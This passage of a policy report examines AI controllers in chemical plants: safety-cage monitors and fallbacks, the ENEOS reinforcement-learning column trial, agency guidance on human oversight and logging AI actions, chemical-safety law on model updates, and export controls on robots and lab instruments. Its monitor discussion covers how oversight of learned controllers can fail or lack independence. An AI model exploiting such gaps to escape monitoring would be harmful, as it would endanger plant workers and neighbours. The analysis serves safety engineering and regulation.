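TR 5469 favours a robust architecture over improving the AI alone. In one arrangement, a monitor watches a learned controller and switches to a simpler backup when the controller's behaviour looks unsafe. The backup may perform worse or simply turn the power off. In another, often called a safety cage, a conventional program lets the AI choose freely within limits and blocks anything outside them.

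The limits have to allow for delay. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 10 metres, the level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the inlet valve takes a minute and a half to close. With $L$ for the level, $v$ for its fastest rise and $\tau$ for the closing time, the monitor should let the AI keep filling only while

$$L + v\tau \le L_{\max}.$$

The monitor must start to close the valve at 9.7 metres, because waiting until 10 metres would be too late. Engineers can check this rule for every possible level, but nobody can check a large neural network for every combination of readings. The rule also works however badly the AI behaves, provided that the monitor has its own level sensor and can close the valve itself.

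Real processes are harder to describe than a tank. A reactor's safe region may depend on temperature, pressure and composition together. Limits tight enough to be certainly safe may leave the AI so little freedom that it only imitates the limiter, and the plant gains nothing from it. Engineers can set looser limits if they have a good model of how the process changes over time, but the protection then depends on that model.

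Monitoring the AI's inputs has a similar weakness. Checking that each reading is in its usual range will miss a combination that never occurred in training, such as a high feed rate on a hot day. A second learned model might recognise the combination, but TR 5469 advises designers to justify the independence of any monitor that uses AI. The same caution applies when several models trained on the same records vote.

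A monitor inside the control system usually shares that system's sensors and network, so it improves basic control but does not count as a separate layer of protection. The plant still needs a safety instrumented system (SIS) in case the monitor fails.

### AI control at ENEOS and after

The butadiene column at Yokkaichi, which an algorithm ran for 35 days in early 2022, is still the most useful industrial case. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to prefer actions that score well.

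Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*, a reprint of the companies' announcement, says they chose this column because conventional automatic control could not replace the operators' judgement there. Turbomachinery International's *Yokogawa's AI Implemented at ENEOS Materials Chemical Facility* reports that the algorithm kept liquid levels steady and made good use of waste heat in varied weather, and that the test resumed after the plant shut down for maintenance. According to Yokogawa, the algorithm had controlled the column for almost a year when ENEOS decided to adopt it in March 2023. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports a lighter load on operators and more stable production.

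The companies announced that the trial had confirmed that such an AI can be used safely in a real plant. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm could control the column, but weak evidence about accidents. If a serious upset happens once every ten years on average, a 35-day test has about a 1% chance of including one, and four years of operation has about a 33% chance. Many controllers, including some poor ones, would therefore be expected to run for four years without trouble.

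The project's narrow scope is more reassuring than its record. The algorithm controls two valves on one column, and the plant's interlocks are still active. Those interlocks should get full credit in the calculation only if the computer that runs the algorithm cannot change them.

In late 2025 Yokogawa announced that Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was using several AI agents based on the same algorithm at the Fadhili gas plant. The toxic hazard is more obvious there, because the agents are used in the part of the process that removes acid gases, including poisonous hydrogen sulphide. Yokogawa mainly claimed savings in energy and chemicals. Several agents that share an algorithm and a network shouldn't count as several layers of protection, since one flaw could affect them all.

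### The nine-agency guidance of December 2025

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies issued in December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial plants. It includes examples of AI at each level of the Purdue model.

| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
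| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that find early signs of faulty equipment |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models that predict maintenance and make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflow, and analysis of plant and office data |

The level 1 entry is surprising because "maintaining a known safe state" is very close to the job of an SIS. But the agencies define AI broadly enough to include the fixed logic in some existing safety systems, so their guidance can't sensibly be read as barring all AI from safety roles. They use language models as their example when they warn against letting AI make safety decisions.

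The distance between two systems on the Purdue model also doesn't determine whether they are independent. A controller and an SIS can both sit near the process and still be separate if they have their own sensors and share no network. A language model at level 4, far from the process, can still affect a valve if an engineer copies its suggested settings into a controller without checking them. The level describes only where a program usually runs, so a designer still has to trace what the program can change.

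The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, they say plants should require a person to step in when a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor triggers it. Plants should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell whether a person, the AI or another machine moved a valve. NSA (2025), the American intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, summarises the advice as keeping a human in the loop for "critical decisions" and integrating AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

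The ENEOS column does not fully follow this advice, since no human approves each valve movement. Requiring approval would probably add little safety, because a decision every 15 minutes would send operators 96 requests a day, nearly all of them routine. They could be more useful approving changes to the algorithm's limits, which are rarer and matter more.

The agencies also want operators to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. They suggest training staff to check it against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what they can see and hear. In the worked example, this training could bring the operator's probability of failure back from 1 towards 0.1. The training works only if the plant keeps instruments whose readings don't pass through the AI.

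Some plants acquire AI that their owners didn't plan for, because suppliers now build models into industrial devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to demand a list of the AI components, ask whether the device can run without the supplier's cloud service, and keep the ability to disable AI features themselves. This is sensible, because an update can give a device a connection that the engineers don't know about, and their analysis of the safety system's independence is then out of date.

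Finally, the agencies recommend that every AI-run process be able to switch to conventional automation or manual operation, and that owners decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. They also say a plant's safety procedures should cover failure of the AI. All of this advice is voluntary, though laws may require some of the same precautions.

The fallback may be harder to arrange than it looks, because conventional automation could not run the two valves at Yokkaichi and an operator would have to adjust them by hand. Operators who used to do this every 15 minutes may be out of practice after four years of watching the algorithm do it, and newer colleagues may never have learned. ENEOS could maintain the skill by having operators run the column themselves on some shifts, though this would use a little more energy and make production less steady.

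## Laws on chemical sites and machinery: do they reach an AI controller?

Official guidance on AI in industrial plants is voluntary. A chemical company's binding duties come mostly from laws on accidents, site security and product safety.

Some of these laws require a result, such as the US Clean Air Act, which gives anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances a general duty to design and maintain a safe facility. The duty applies whatever causes a chemical release, so it automatically covers releases caused by an AI controller. But the owner may not learn whether its precautions were good enough until a regulator or court judges them after an accident.

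Other laws require a procedure, such as analysing each change before making it. These laws give the owner clearer instructions, but only for events that count as a change. A law that names AI can go further and require, for example, records of how a developer trained a model. But it must define which systems it covers, and a dangerous plant can fall outside that definition.

### Is a new model a change?

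The main American rule is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator. It applies above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas like butadiene. The Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Program Directive 12249* (2023) calls the rule "performance-oriented" because it emphasises management controls over specific engineering guidelines. The owner therefore has to analyse the hazards and decide whether a neural network may run a reactor.

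Before making any change to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will take or last, and who must authorise it. The rule's binding text doesn't mention software here, but it treats controls, alarms and interlocks as process equipment. A non-binding appendix lists revisions to computer programs among its examples of equipment changes. Installing an AI controller is clearly a change, and installing a new version of one almost certainly is too.

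The rule requires no review for a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump with the same rating as the old one. A supplier might argue that a retrained model qualifies, but the comparison with a pump is weak, because two neural networks with the same average performance can respond very differently to a rare combination of readings. Whether the model qualifies depends largely on how the owner wrote the specification. If it only says that the controller must keep the level in a tank between 2 and 3 metres, nearly any competent model satisfies it, but if it identifies the exact version of the model, every retraining is a change.

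The rule is harder to apply to a controller that keeps learning while it runs. If the controller adjusted itself every 15 minutes, it would change about 35,000 times a year, and nobody could review each adjustment beforehand. As with laboratory protocols, the owner could instead review the learning process and its limits once, and treat any adjustment outside those limits as a new change. OSHA's rule already requires written safe limits for things like temperature and pressure, but it doesn't specify whether one review of a learning process would be enough.

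For occasional updates, engineers could run the old and new models on a year of recorded plant data and examine the cases where they disagree. If each model made 35,000 decisions and they differed noticeably in 0.1% of them, the engineers would have 35 cases to study, which is manageable. But the review would miss dangerous conditions that didn't occur that year.

Replacing permanent staff with AI could also exempt an isolated site from OSHA's rule, so its owner might no longer have to review changes to the AI under that rule. OSHA exempts remote facilities that employees visit only periodically, because its job is to protect workers. Most chemical plants wouldn't qualify, because a site must be far from all other buildings, processes and people.

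### EPA's rule and the 2026 proposal

Such a site could still fall under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, which also covers harm outside the site. CustomsMobile's *Management of change* reproduces one of the programme's provisions, which has nearly the same wording as OSHA's duty to review changes. The EPA provision applies to plants in the strictest of the programme's three tiers. Whether an update is a "replacement in kind" is therefore the same question under both rules.

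EPA expanded the programme in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes to reverse part of that expansion. The proposal addresses 14 issues and would rescind several of the most significant 2024 amendments, according to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) by the American law firm Spencer Fane. EPA estimates that the proposal would save about $240 million a year. Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December.

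The proposal doesn't seem to target the duty to review changes, so it would probably make little direct difference to an AI update. But it would alter a 2024 requirement for some plants to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. These can include keeping less of a poison on site, which limits the danger whatever controls the plant.

### Chemical-site security since 2023

EPA's programme deals with accidental releases. From 2007, a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), dealt with attacks. Officials classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Each high-risk facility had to meet 18 performance standards, including one for cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections.

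CFATS expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Congress had still not restored it by November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*, and GAO had reported the same two months earlier.

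High-risk sites now decide for themselves what security they need. CISA, which ran CFATS, can't require them to assess their security or penalise them for weaknesses. It offers voluntary help, but the staff available for this work fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025.

The lapse also ended the screening of about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. The screening cost CISA about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that CISA find a voluntary replacement, but CISA disagreed.

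For an AI controller, losing the cybersecurity standard probably matters more than losing the watchlist checks, because those checks cannot be applied to a model. A cybersecurity inspector could at least have asked who was able to change the controller and whether the plant would detect a change.

### Seveso III

The European Union deals with major chemical accidents through the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976. The directive requires operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to be able to prove to the authorities that they have done so.

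The other duties depend on how much dangerous material a site holds. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. Every covered site must have a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also submit a safety report, and inspectors normally visit it every year.

Before making a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must review its safety documents, update them where necessary and tell the authority about the updates. An AI update can trigger this duty, because the directive covers modifications to a process as well as to equipment. But the operator first judges whether the consequences could be significant, so the authority may never hear about an update that the operator wrongly considers minor.

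Seveso III falls somewhere between the two American approaches. OSHA requires operators to review nearly every change but not to notify the government, while Seveso III requires them to notify it of the changes that matter most. Neither generally requires the government's permission for an update.

### Which chemical plants the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Chemical plants are not a separate high-risk category, so an AI system in a plant becomes high-risk mainly in one of two ways.

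One way the Act could reach an AI controller is through its list of sensitive uses. For infrastructure, the list covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include chemical manufacturing. The list probably covers an AI system that shuts off chlorine leaks at a waterworks, but it does not cover one that does the same at the factory that made the chlorine, although the factory may hold far more of it.

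AI can also be high-risk through product-safety law, if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Pressure equipment is one such product. An AI device that shuts down an overpressurised vessel could therefore be high-risk whatever the chemical plant makes.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The sensitive-use duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and the product duties start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a legal analysis, adds that the European Commission may limit some product duties where other EU law gives equal protection.

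| AI system | Position under the AI Act | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts off leaking chlorine at a waterworks | Probably high-risk, as part of water supply | December 2027 |
| Does the same at a chlorine factory | Not on the infrastructure list | None by this route |
| Limits the pressure in a vessel that needs outside assessment | High-risk through pressure-equipment law | August 2028 |
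| Stops a dangerous compressor | Left to machinery law | August 2028, under that law |
| Adjusts a reactor to raise its yield | Disputed if a failure could endanger people | Depends on the product |

The last row matters most for a controller like the one at ENEOS. Mondaq reports that the amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, but treat AI as a safety component if its failure could endanger health and safety. A reactor controller could fit both descriptions. An owner might argue that it only improves yield, because a separate safety system would stop any dangerous error, and a regulator might reply that the separate system sometimes fails. The regulator's argument is better for a reactor holding toxic chemicals, though it could also make almost every process controller a safety component.

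When the duties take effect in August 2028, they will apply to systems already in service only if their designs change significantly after that date, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Retraining a network on new data without altering its structure may or may not count as a significant change. A company that installs a controller before the deadline therefore has a reason to describe every later update as minor.

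### Machinery from January 2027

New machinery must meet the EU's Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. A correction to the text moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a consultancy. In a chemical plant, a compressor, pump or mixer usually counts as machinery, but a distillation column without moving parts does not.

The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable product rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these will apply from August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission on workplace-safety standards, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

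Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components in machinery without equivalent rules for two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on data governance or quality management.

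This criticism is largely right, but existing rules cover part of the gap. The Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also requires machinery to keep a log of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body Eurogip, notes that the general safety requirements still apply and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards even before AI standards for machinery exist.

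The meaning of "self-evolving" is uncertain. The term clearly covers a safety component that learns while it works, but it may not cover a frozen network that its supplier retrains every few months, since the machine never changes its own behaviour. If frozen networks are excluded, a supplier could avoid this assessment by retraining the network at its own office instead of letting it learn in the factory.

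### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, controls chemicals and the purposes for which people hold them. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one with ordinary industrial uses, such as the chlorine that treats water. The ban applies whether a person or a program releases the chemical. Countries must make the treaty's prohibitions binding on the people and companies under their jurisdiction, so using AI to break them would give the violator no additional defence.

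The treaty sorts some chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and the treaty limits their production very strictly. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

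Countries declare plants that handle more than set quantities of certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them to check that production matches the declarations. A site that makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, normally becomes open to routine inspection once it produces more than 200 tonnes a year. If a new controller raised a site's annual phosgene output from 180 to 220 tonnes, the treaty would cover the extra production, but the country wouldn't have to declare the controller. Some large chemical works also hold large amounts of poisonous chemicals that aren't on any schedule.

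The OPCW has approached AI mainly as a technology that could help people design toxic chemicals or help inspectors find them. In 2025, a temporary working group of its scientific advisers began a study of the subject, due to run through 2026. No OPCW decision appears to set rules for AI that operates a declared plant. It is reasonable for the organisation to leave such rules to others, because its inspectors' task is to detect weapons production, and they have no general mandate to prevent leaks.

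### An update at two in the morning

Suppose a plant holds 30 tonnes of chlorine and uses a learned controller to run a reactor. The operator's contract lets the supplier install updates remotely. The supplier installs a retrained version at two in the morning while the reactor is running, and nobody tells the staff on shift.

In the United States, the plant is well above the thresholds for OSHA's and EPA's rules. After the review, someone authorised under the employer's own procedure must approve the update, but no government official has to. A contract that permits all future updates would hardly be enough, because nobody can assess the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet.

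OSHA also requires affected operators to be told about a change and trained in it before "start-up" of that part of the process. The wording suits new pipes, which workers fit while the equipment is off. But if an AI controller is updated while the reactor keeps running, there is no start-up. The sensible reading is that operators must be trained before the new version takes control, but the wording is open to dispute.

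It is similarly unclear whether the rule's contractor provisions cover the supplier. They apply to specialty work "on or adjacent to" a hazardous process. An engineer who changes the controller remotely is arguably working on the process, though the drafters probably had on-site workers in mind. If the provisions apply, the employer must look into the supplier's safety record and tell the supplier about the hazards.

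In the European Union, the same stock makes the plant an upper-tier Seveso site. The operator has to assess the update and, if it could significantly affect major-accident hazards, inform the authority before making it. If the controller is also high-risk under the AI Act, an update beyond the changes planned for in the original assessment may require a new assessment. The supplier usually remains responsible for that assessment. The operator might have become the legal provider if it had retrained the model itself, and Mondaq reports that the original provider would then have to share documentation and known failure modes.

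| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the update | A person named by the employer's procedure | The operator, plus an outside assessor in some high-risk cases |
| Notice to the government | None required by the duty to review changes | Required if the hazard could change significantly |
| Documents | The employer's review, with updated safety information and procedures | Updated Seveso documents, with AI or machinery records where those laws apply |
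| Main responsibility for plant safety | The employer or owner | The site operator |
| Supplier's responsibility | Contract, state liability law and perhaps contractor duties | Contract, product law and product liability |

If the new version nearly caused a catastrophic release, OSHA would require the employer to start investigating within 48 hours, even if nobody was hurt. If the incident involved a contractor's work, the investigation team would have to include someone from the contractor. The investigators would need a copy of the old model to tell whether the update was at fault, but the rule doesn't specifically require the plant to keep one.

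The supplier could also have to pay for injuries. American states differ on whether software counts as a product for this purpose. New EU liability rules clearly cover software and can make a manufacturer liable for defects introduced by its updates. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they compensate injured people but not a company's lost production.

Past penalties suggest that site owners risk larger fines than their suppliers do. In 2010, an English court fined Total £3.6 million over the Buncefield explosion, and the firms that had made and installed the faulty safety switch £1,000 each. Fines vary with a company's means and fault, so those for AI suppliers could be different. Still, the case gives a plant's owner a reason not to rely on fear of punishment to keep a supplier careful.

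The company that runs the plant could resolve much of the legal uncertainty by changing its contract with the supplier. The supplier would deliver each update to a test computer, and the plant's engineers would review it, brief the operators and install it during the day. The company that has to approve each update would then be the only one able to install it. Urgent security fixes would arrive more slowly, so the plant would need a faster review for those.

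## Export controls on robots and laboratory and chemical equipment

Export controls apply when a company wants to sell equipment abroad, which is earlier than the laws on chemical sites, which apply once a reactor and its controller are in place. These controls mostly concern where a machine is going and who will receive it, so they are poorly suited to software that directs a machine from another country.

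### How an export control works

A dual-use item is a product, program or piece of technical information with both civilian and weapons uses. Governments list such items and require a licence to export them, at least to some countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the main list. Each entry has a code, such as 3A069 for certain laboratory instruments, where the 3 stands for a broad category and the A for equipment. A related entry, 3E069, covers the technology for making those instruments.

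Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell a chemical reactor abroad. It first compares the reactor's volume and materials with the thresholds on the list. If the reactor matches an entry, the company checks whether it needs a licence for the destination, since the requirement varies by country. It also checks the buyer against lists of restricted organisations. If the company needs a licence, officials judge its application under a policy set in advance for that item and destination. The policy may be case-by-case review or a "presumption of denial", under which officials normally refuse.

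An American product that matches no entry on the control list is classed as EAR99, and companies can usually export it without a licence. They may need one if the destination, the buyer or the intended use is restricted (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A rule that covers unlisted goods because of a suspected weapons use is called a catch-all. According to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a paper by researchers linked to the peace institute SIPRI, the European catch-all applies when the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the goods might be destined for a weapons programme. A catch-all can therefore cover an ordinary robot, but only if somebody knows or suspects that it is meant for such a programme.

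Some export controls apply to the buyer, regardless of what the equipment can do. In 2022 and 2023, the Texas company Plexon sold eight systems for recording brain activity to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences through a distributor. The academy had been on BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations since December 2021, partly because of its research into purported "brain-control weaponry", so the sales needed a licence that Plexon didn't have. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports that the company agreed in August 2026 to a penalty of $1.7 million for goods worth about $180,000. BIS suspended the penalty and will waive it if Plexon passes an audit and commits no further violations for five years.

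The effectiveness of a list of restricted organisations depends on how well it covers related companies. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms owned at least 50% by listed organisations, then suspended this change during trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

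### Technology that never leaves the building

Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule exists because people can carry knowledge home without customs officers detecting it. If the Ohio company showed a Chinese engineer the production drawings for a controlled instrument, it could need a licence even if the drawings never left the office. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

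Entry 3E069 covers technology for developing or producing the instruments, not for operating them, so the Chinese engineer could run samples through a finished instrument in Ohio without a licence under that entry.

An AI assistant has no nationality, so letting it read a company's export-controlled drawings isn't a deemed export. But if a foreign engineer could learn what is in the drawings by asking the assistant questions, the company would probably have released the technology to the engineer.

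### The four supplier groups

If only one country refuses to sell a machine, the buyer can look for a seller in another country. Governments therefore coordinate their export control lists through four informal groups. None is a treaty organisation, and each member decides on its own licences.

| Group | Formed | Main subject | Members | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75, after India's first nuclear test | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use goods | 48 | Yes | Yes |
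| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 43, including the EU itself | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, by seven Western powers | Missiles, rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | No | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, to replace a Cold War system | Conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods | 42 | No | Yes |

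Most European countries, the United States and Japan belong to all four, while India belongs to all except the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. Russia can do this in every group except the Australia Group, which matters most for laboratories and chemical plants.

National lists often copy the groups' wording. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774* (2024), for instance, takes its descriptions directly from a Wassenaar list. The European Union combines the four groups' lists into one. Some countries outside the groups have used the EU list as a model, so the thresholds reach beyond the groups' members.

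### What the lists measure

These are the main thresholds for the equipment this report is about, slightly simplified.

| Equipment | Group | What brings it onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and their grippers or tools | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Special design to meet safety standards for handling high explosives, or a rating to withstand more than 50,000 grays of radiation |
| Robots | Wassenaar Arrangement | Special design for potentially explosive munitions environments, a rating above 5,000 grays, or special design to work above 30,000 metres |
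| Remote manipulators | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Ability to reach through or over a hot-cell wall at least 0.6 metres thick |
| Biological containment | Australia Group | A complete facility at biosafety level 3 or 4 |
| Fermenters | Australia Group | A volume of at least 20 litres and the ability to grow microbes or live cells without releasing aerosols |
| Chemical reactors | Australia Group | A volume between 100 and 20,000 litres, with every surface that touches the chemicals made of a resistant material such as glass, tantalum or a high-nickel alloy |

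A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation. About 5 grays to the whole body is often fatal to a person, and the robots on the nuclear list can survive roughly 10,000 times that dose.

Nearly all of these thresholds concern whether a machine is physically suited to hazardous work. According to a US rule reprinted by vLex, the Australia Group even covers some repair assemblies for glass-lined reactors, because they could bring an old reactor back into service for making weapons. This approach makes sense because the groups wanted to stop states from building weapons plants. Such a plant needs equipment that resists acid or radiation, and a customs officer can check a vessel's volume and lining.

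A machine's classification hardly depends on who or what commands it. The Wassenaar definition of a robot requires that users can program it, and either a fixed script or a neural network satisfies this. The nuclear list describes remote manipulators as translating the actions of a "human operator" to an arm on the other side of a wall. On a strict reading, an arm built only for an AI controller might fall outside this description, though an arm sold with a joystick stays on the list even if the buyer later connects an AI model to it.

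The lists include some control equipment. The nuclear list covers control units specially designed for its robots, and the Australia Group's list covers units that can monitor and control two or more conditions at once, such as temperature and acidity, in a listed fermenter. But a general-purpose language model on an ordinary server is neither specially designed for a particular robot nor a component of a fermenter.

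The Wassenaar members' entry on robots once covered machines that could analyse a three-dimensional scene in real time and use the result to write or modify their own programs. This came closer to controlling a robot's intelligence, but the members deleted it in the late 2010s, when civilian industry already used machine vision widely. A new threshold based on AI would probably become outdated even faster.

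### The American rule on cell and protein instruments

In January 2025 the United States restricted exports of two kinds of laboratory instrument because of their link to AI. The first is the flow cytometer, which passes cells through a laser beam one at a time and measures the light from each. Entry 3A069 covers models that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or that are specially designed for spectral analysis, which records a wide range of colours from each cell. The second is the mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. The entry covers models specially designed for use with liquid chromatography to study whole proteins instead of fragments.

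According to BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), the agency was worried that hostile countries could train AI systems on the large, high-quality biological datasets the two instruments can produce. Its examples of military uses include enhancing human performance, connecting brains to machines, new synthetic materials "and possibly biological weapons". Neither instrument is itself particularly good at making or releasing anything dangerous.

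For this argument to hold, another country must buy the instrument, collect useful data, train a model on it, and then turn the model's output into something of military value. Each step is plausible, but the rule doesn't estimate how much American instruments contribute to any of them or identify a model trained this way. The rule also makes no distinction based on whether AI operates the instrument. The list includes a 30-channel cytometer when a technician runs every sample, but not one with 20 ordinary channels, even if an AI model chooses every experiment.

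Exports to close American allies need no licence. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for Macau, for countries such as Iran that the United States treats as sponsors of terrorism, and for a group of countries that includes China and Russia. It reviews other applications case by case, though an existing exception lets exporters send the instruments to many countries without applying. The entry does not cover instruments that American regulators have cleared as medical devices. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) notes that both types of instrument were under an entry with relatively light controls before the rule.

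American exporters objected to the controls. The US-China Business Council pointed out in its *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* that one Chinese firm had already published details of a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another had one with 38. It added that makers of mass spectrometers in Singapore, Britain and the European Union could keep selling to China without an American licence. The council complained that BIS had issued the rule four days before a change of president, with immediate effect and without consulting industry. It wanted an exemption for hospitals and medical research, and a clear statement that the controls don't cover repairs and upgrades.

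The council represents more than 270 companies that do business in China, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its figures on lost sales come from a survey of its own members, in which 43% said they had felt the effects of American export controls. Of those, 48% said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors, or about one member in five overall. The channel counts are stronger evidence because anyone can check them, but a count in a brochure doesn't show that an instrument works as well as an American one.

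The rule took effect as an interim rule, which is binding while BIS considers comments. The White House budget office cleared a final version on 11 December 2025, according to the blog post *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). BIS does not appear to have published it in the year since, and Miller & Chevalier's review of the period to mid-2026 mentions no change to the controls. The interim rule is therefore probably still in force, but nobody outside the government knows whether the final version would raise or lower the thresholds.

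### Robots in 2026: selling abroad and buying from abroad

Export controls, which keep domestic machines from foreign buyers, are easy to confuse with restrictions on imports and government purchases, which keep foreign machines from domestic buyers. Governments usually restrict foreign machines because they might be used to spy, be made to fail on command or leave the country dependent on their supplier. In September 2025, for example, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs, but it does not stop an American company from selling a robot abroad.

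The main American export measures on robotic machines in 2026 loosened the rules on drones. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that in August the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised one threshold for stricter controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours, partly because buyers could already get comparable drones elsewhere. Stricter controls remain for drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and for cheap drones that carry sensitive cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove those parts.

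The United States appears to have issued no new export controls on factory or laboratory robots in 2026. The drone thresholds resemble the older ones for robots and reactors, because they depend mostly on endurance, range and payload. A drone doesn't need an export licence just because an AI model flies it.

### When the customer never receives the machine

Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, who can use machines without owning them. Suppose a laboratory in Boston has a fermenter that meets the Australia Group's threshold. Sending the fermenter to a customer abroad might require a licence, but letting the customer direct it over the internet is not an export of the fermenter, because it stays in Boston.

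Other parts of the arrangement might still count as exports. The table summarises Brockmann and colleagues' step-by-step analysis of them.

| What the customer sends or receives | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Samples or products shipped across a border | Yes, if they are on a list or a catch-all applies |
| Instructions for the experiment | Rarely, because they would have to contain controlled technology |
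| Results and analysis | Possibly, though an exemption for basic research covers much early-stage work |
| Access to the laboratory's software through a website | Depends on the software and on how the country defines an export |
| Help from staff in designing the experiment | Possibly, as technical assistance to a weapons programme |

The fourth row is the most uncertain, because the customer uses the program on the provider's servers without downloading it, and governments differ on whether access to controlled software counts as an export. This may rarely matter now, because the Australia Group's lists don't include software for running cloud laboratories, although they do include software for some DNA-making machines.

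If the customer uses the laboratory's own materials and wants only data back, customs officers have no shipment to inspect. The catch-all then depends on the laboratory knowing that something is wrong. Brockmann and colleagues find that providers have few warning signs, especially when an experiment doesn't use a listed organism or chemical.

Another American rule narrows the gap by forbidding American citizens and companies to support the development of chemical or biological weapons, including through services they know may help. A Boston laboratory that knowingly ran an experiment for a foreign weapons programme would break this rule even if nothing left the building. But like the catch-all, the rule doesn't cover a laboratory that has been deceived.

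Investigators would have good records, since an automated laboratory logs every step. Proving a crime is harder, because many countries require evidence that the exporter intended to break the rules. If an AI model designed the experiment, a customer could claim not to have understood it, and a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as the customer's messages to the model.

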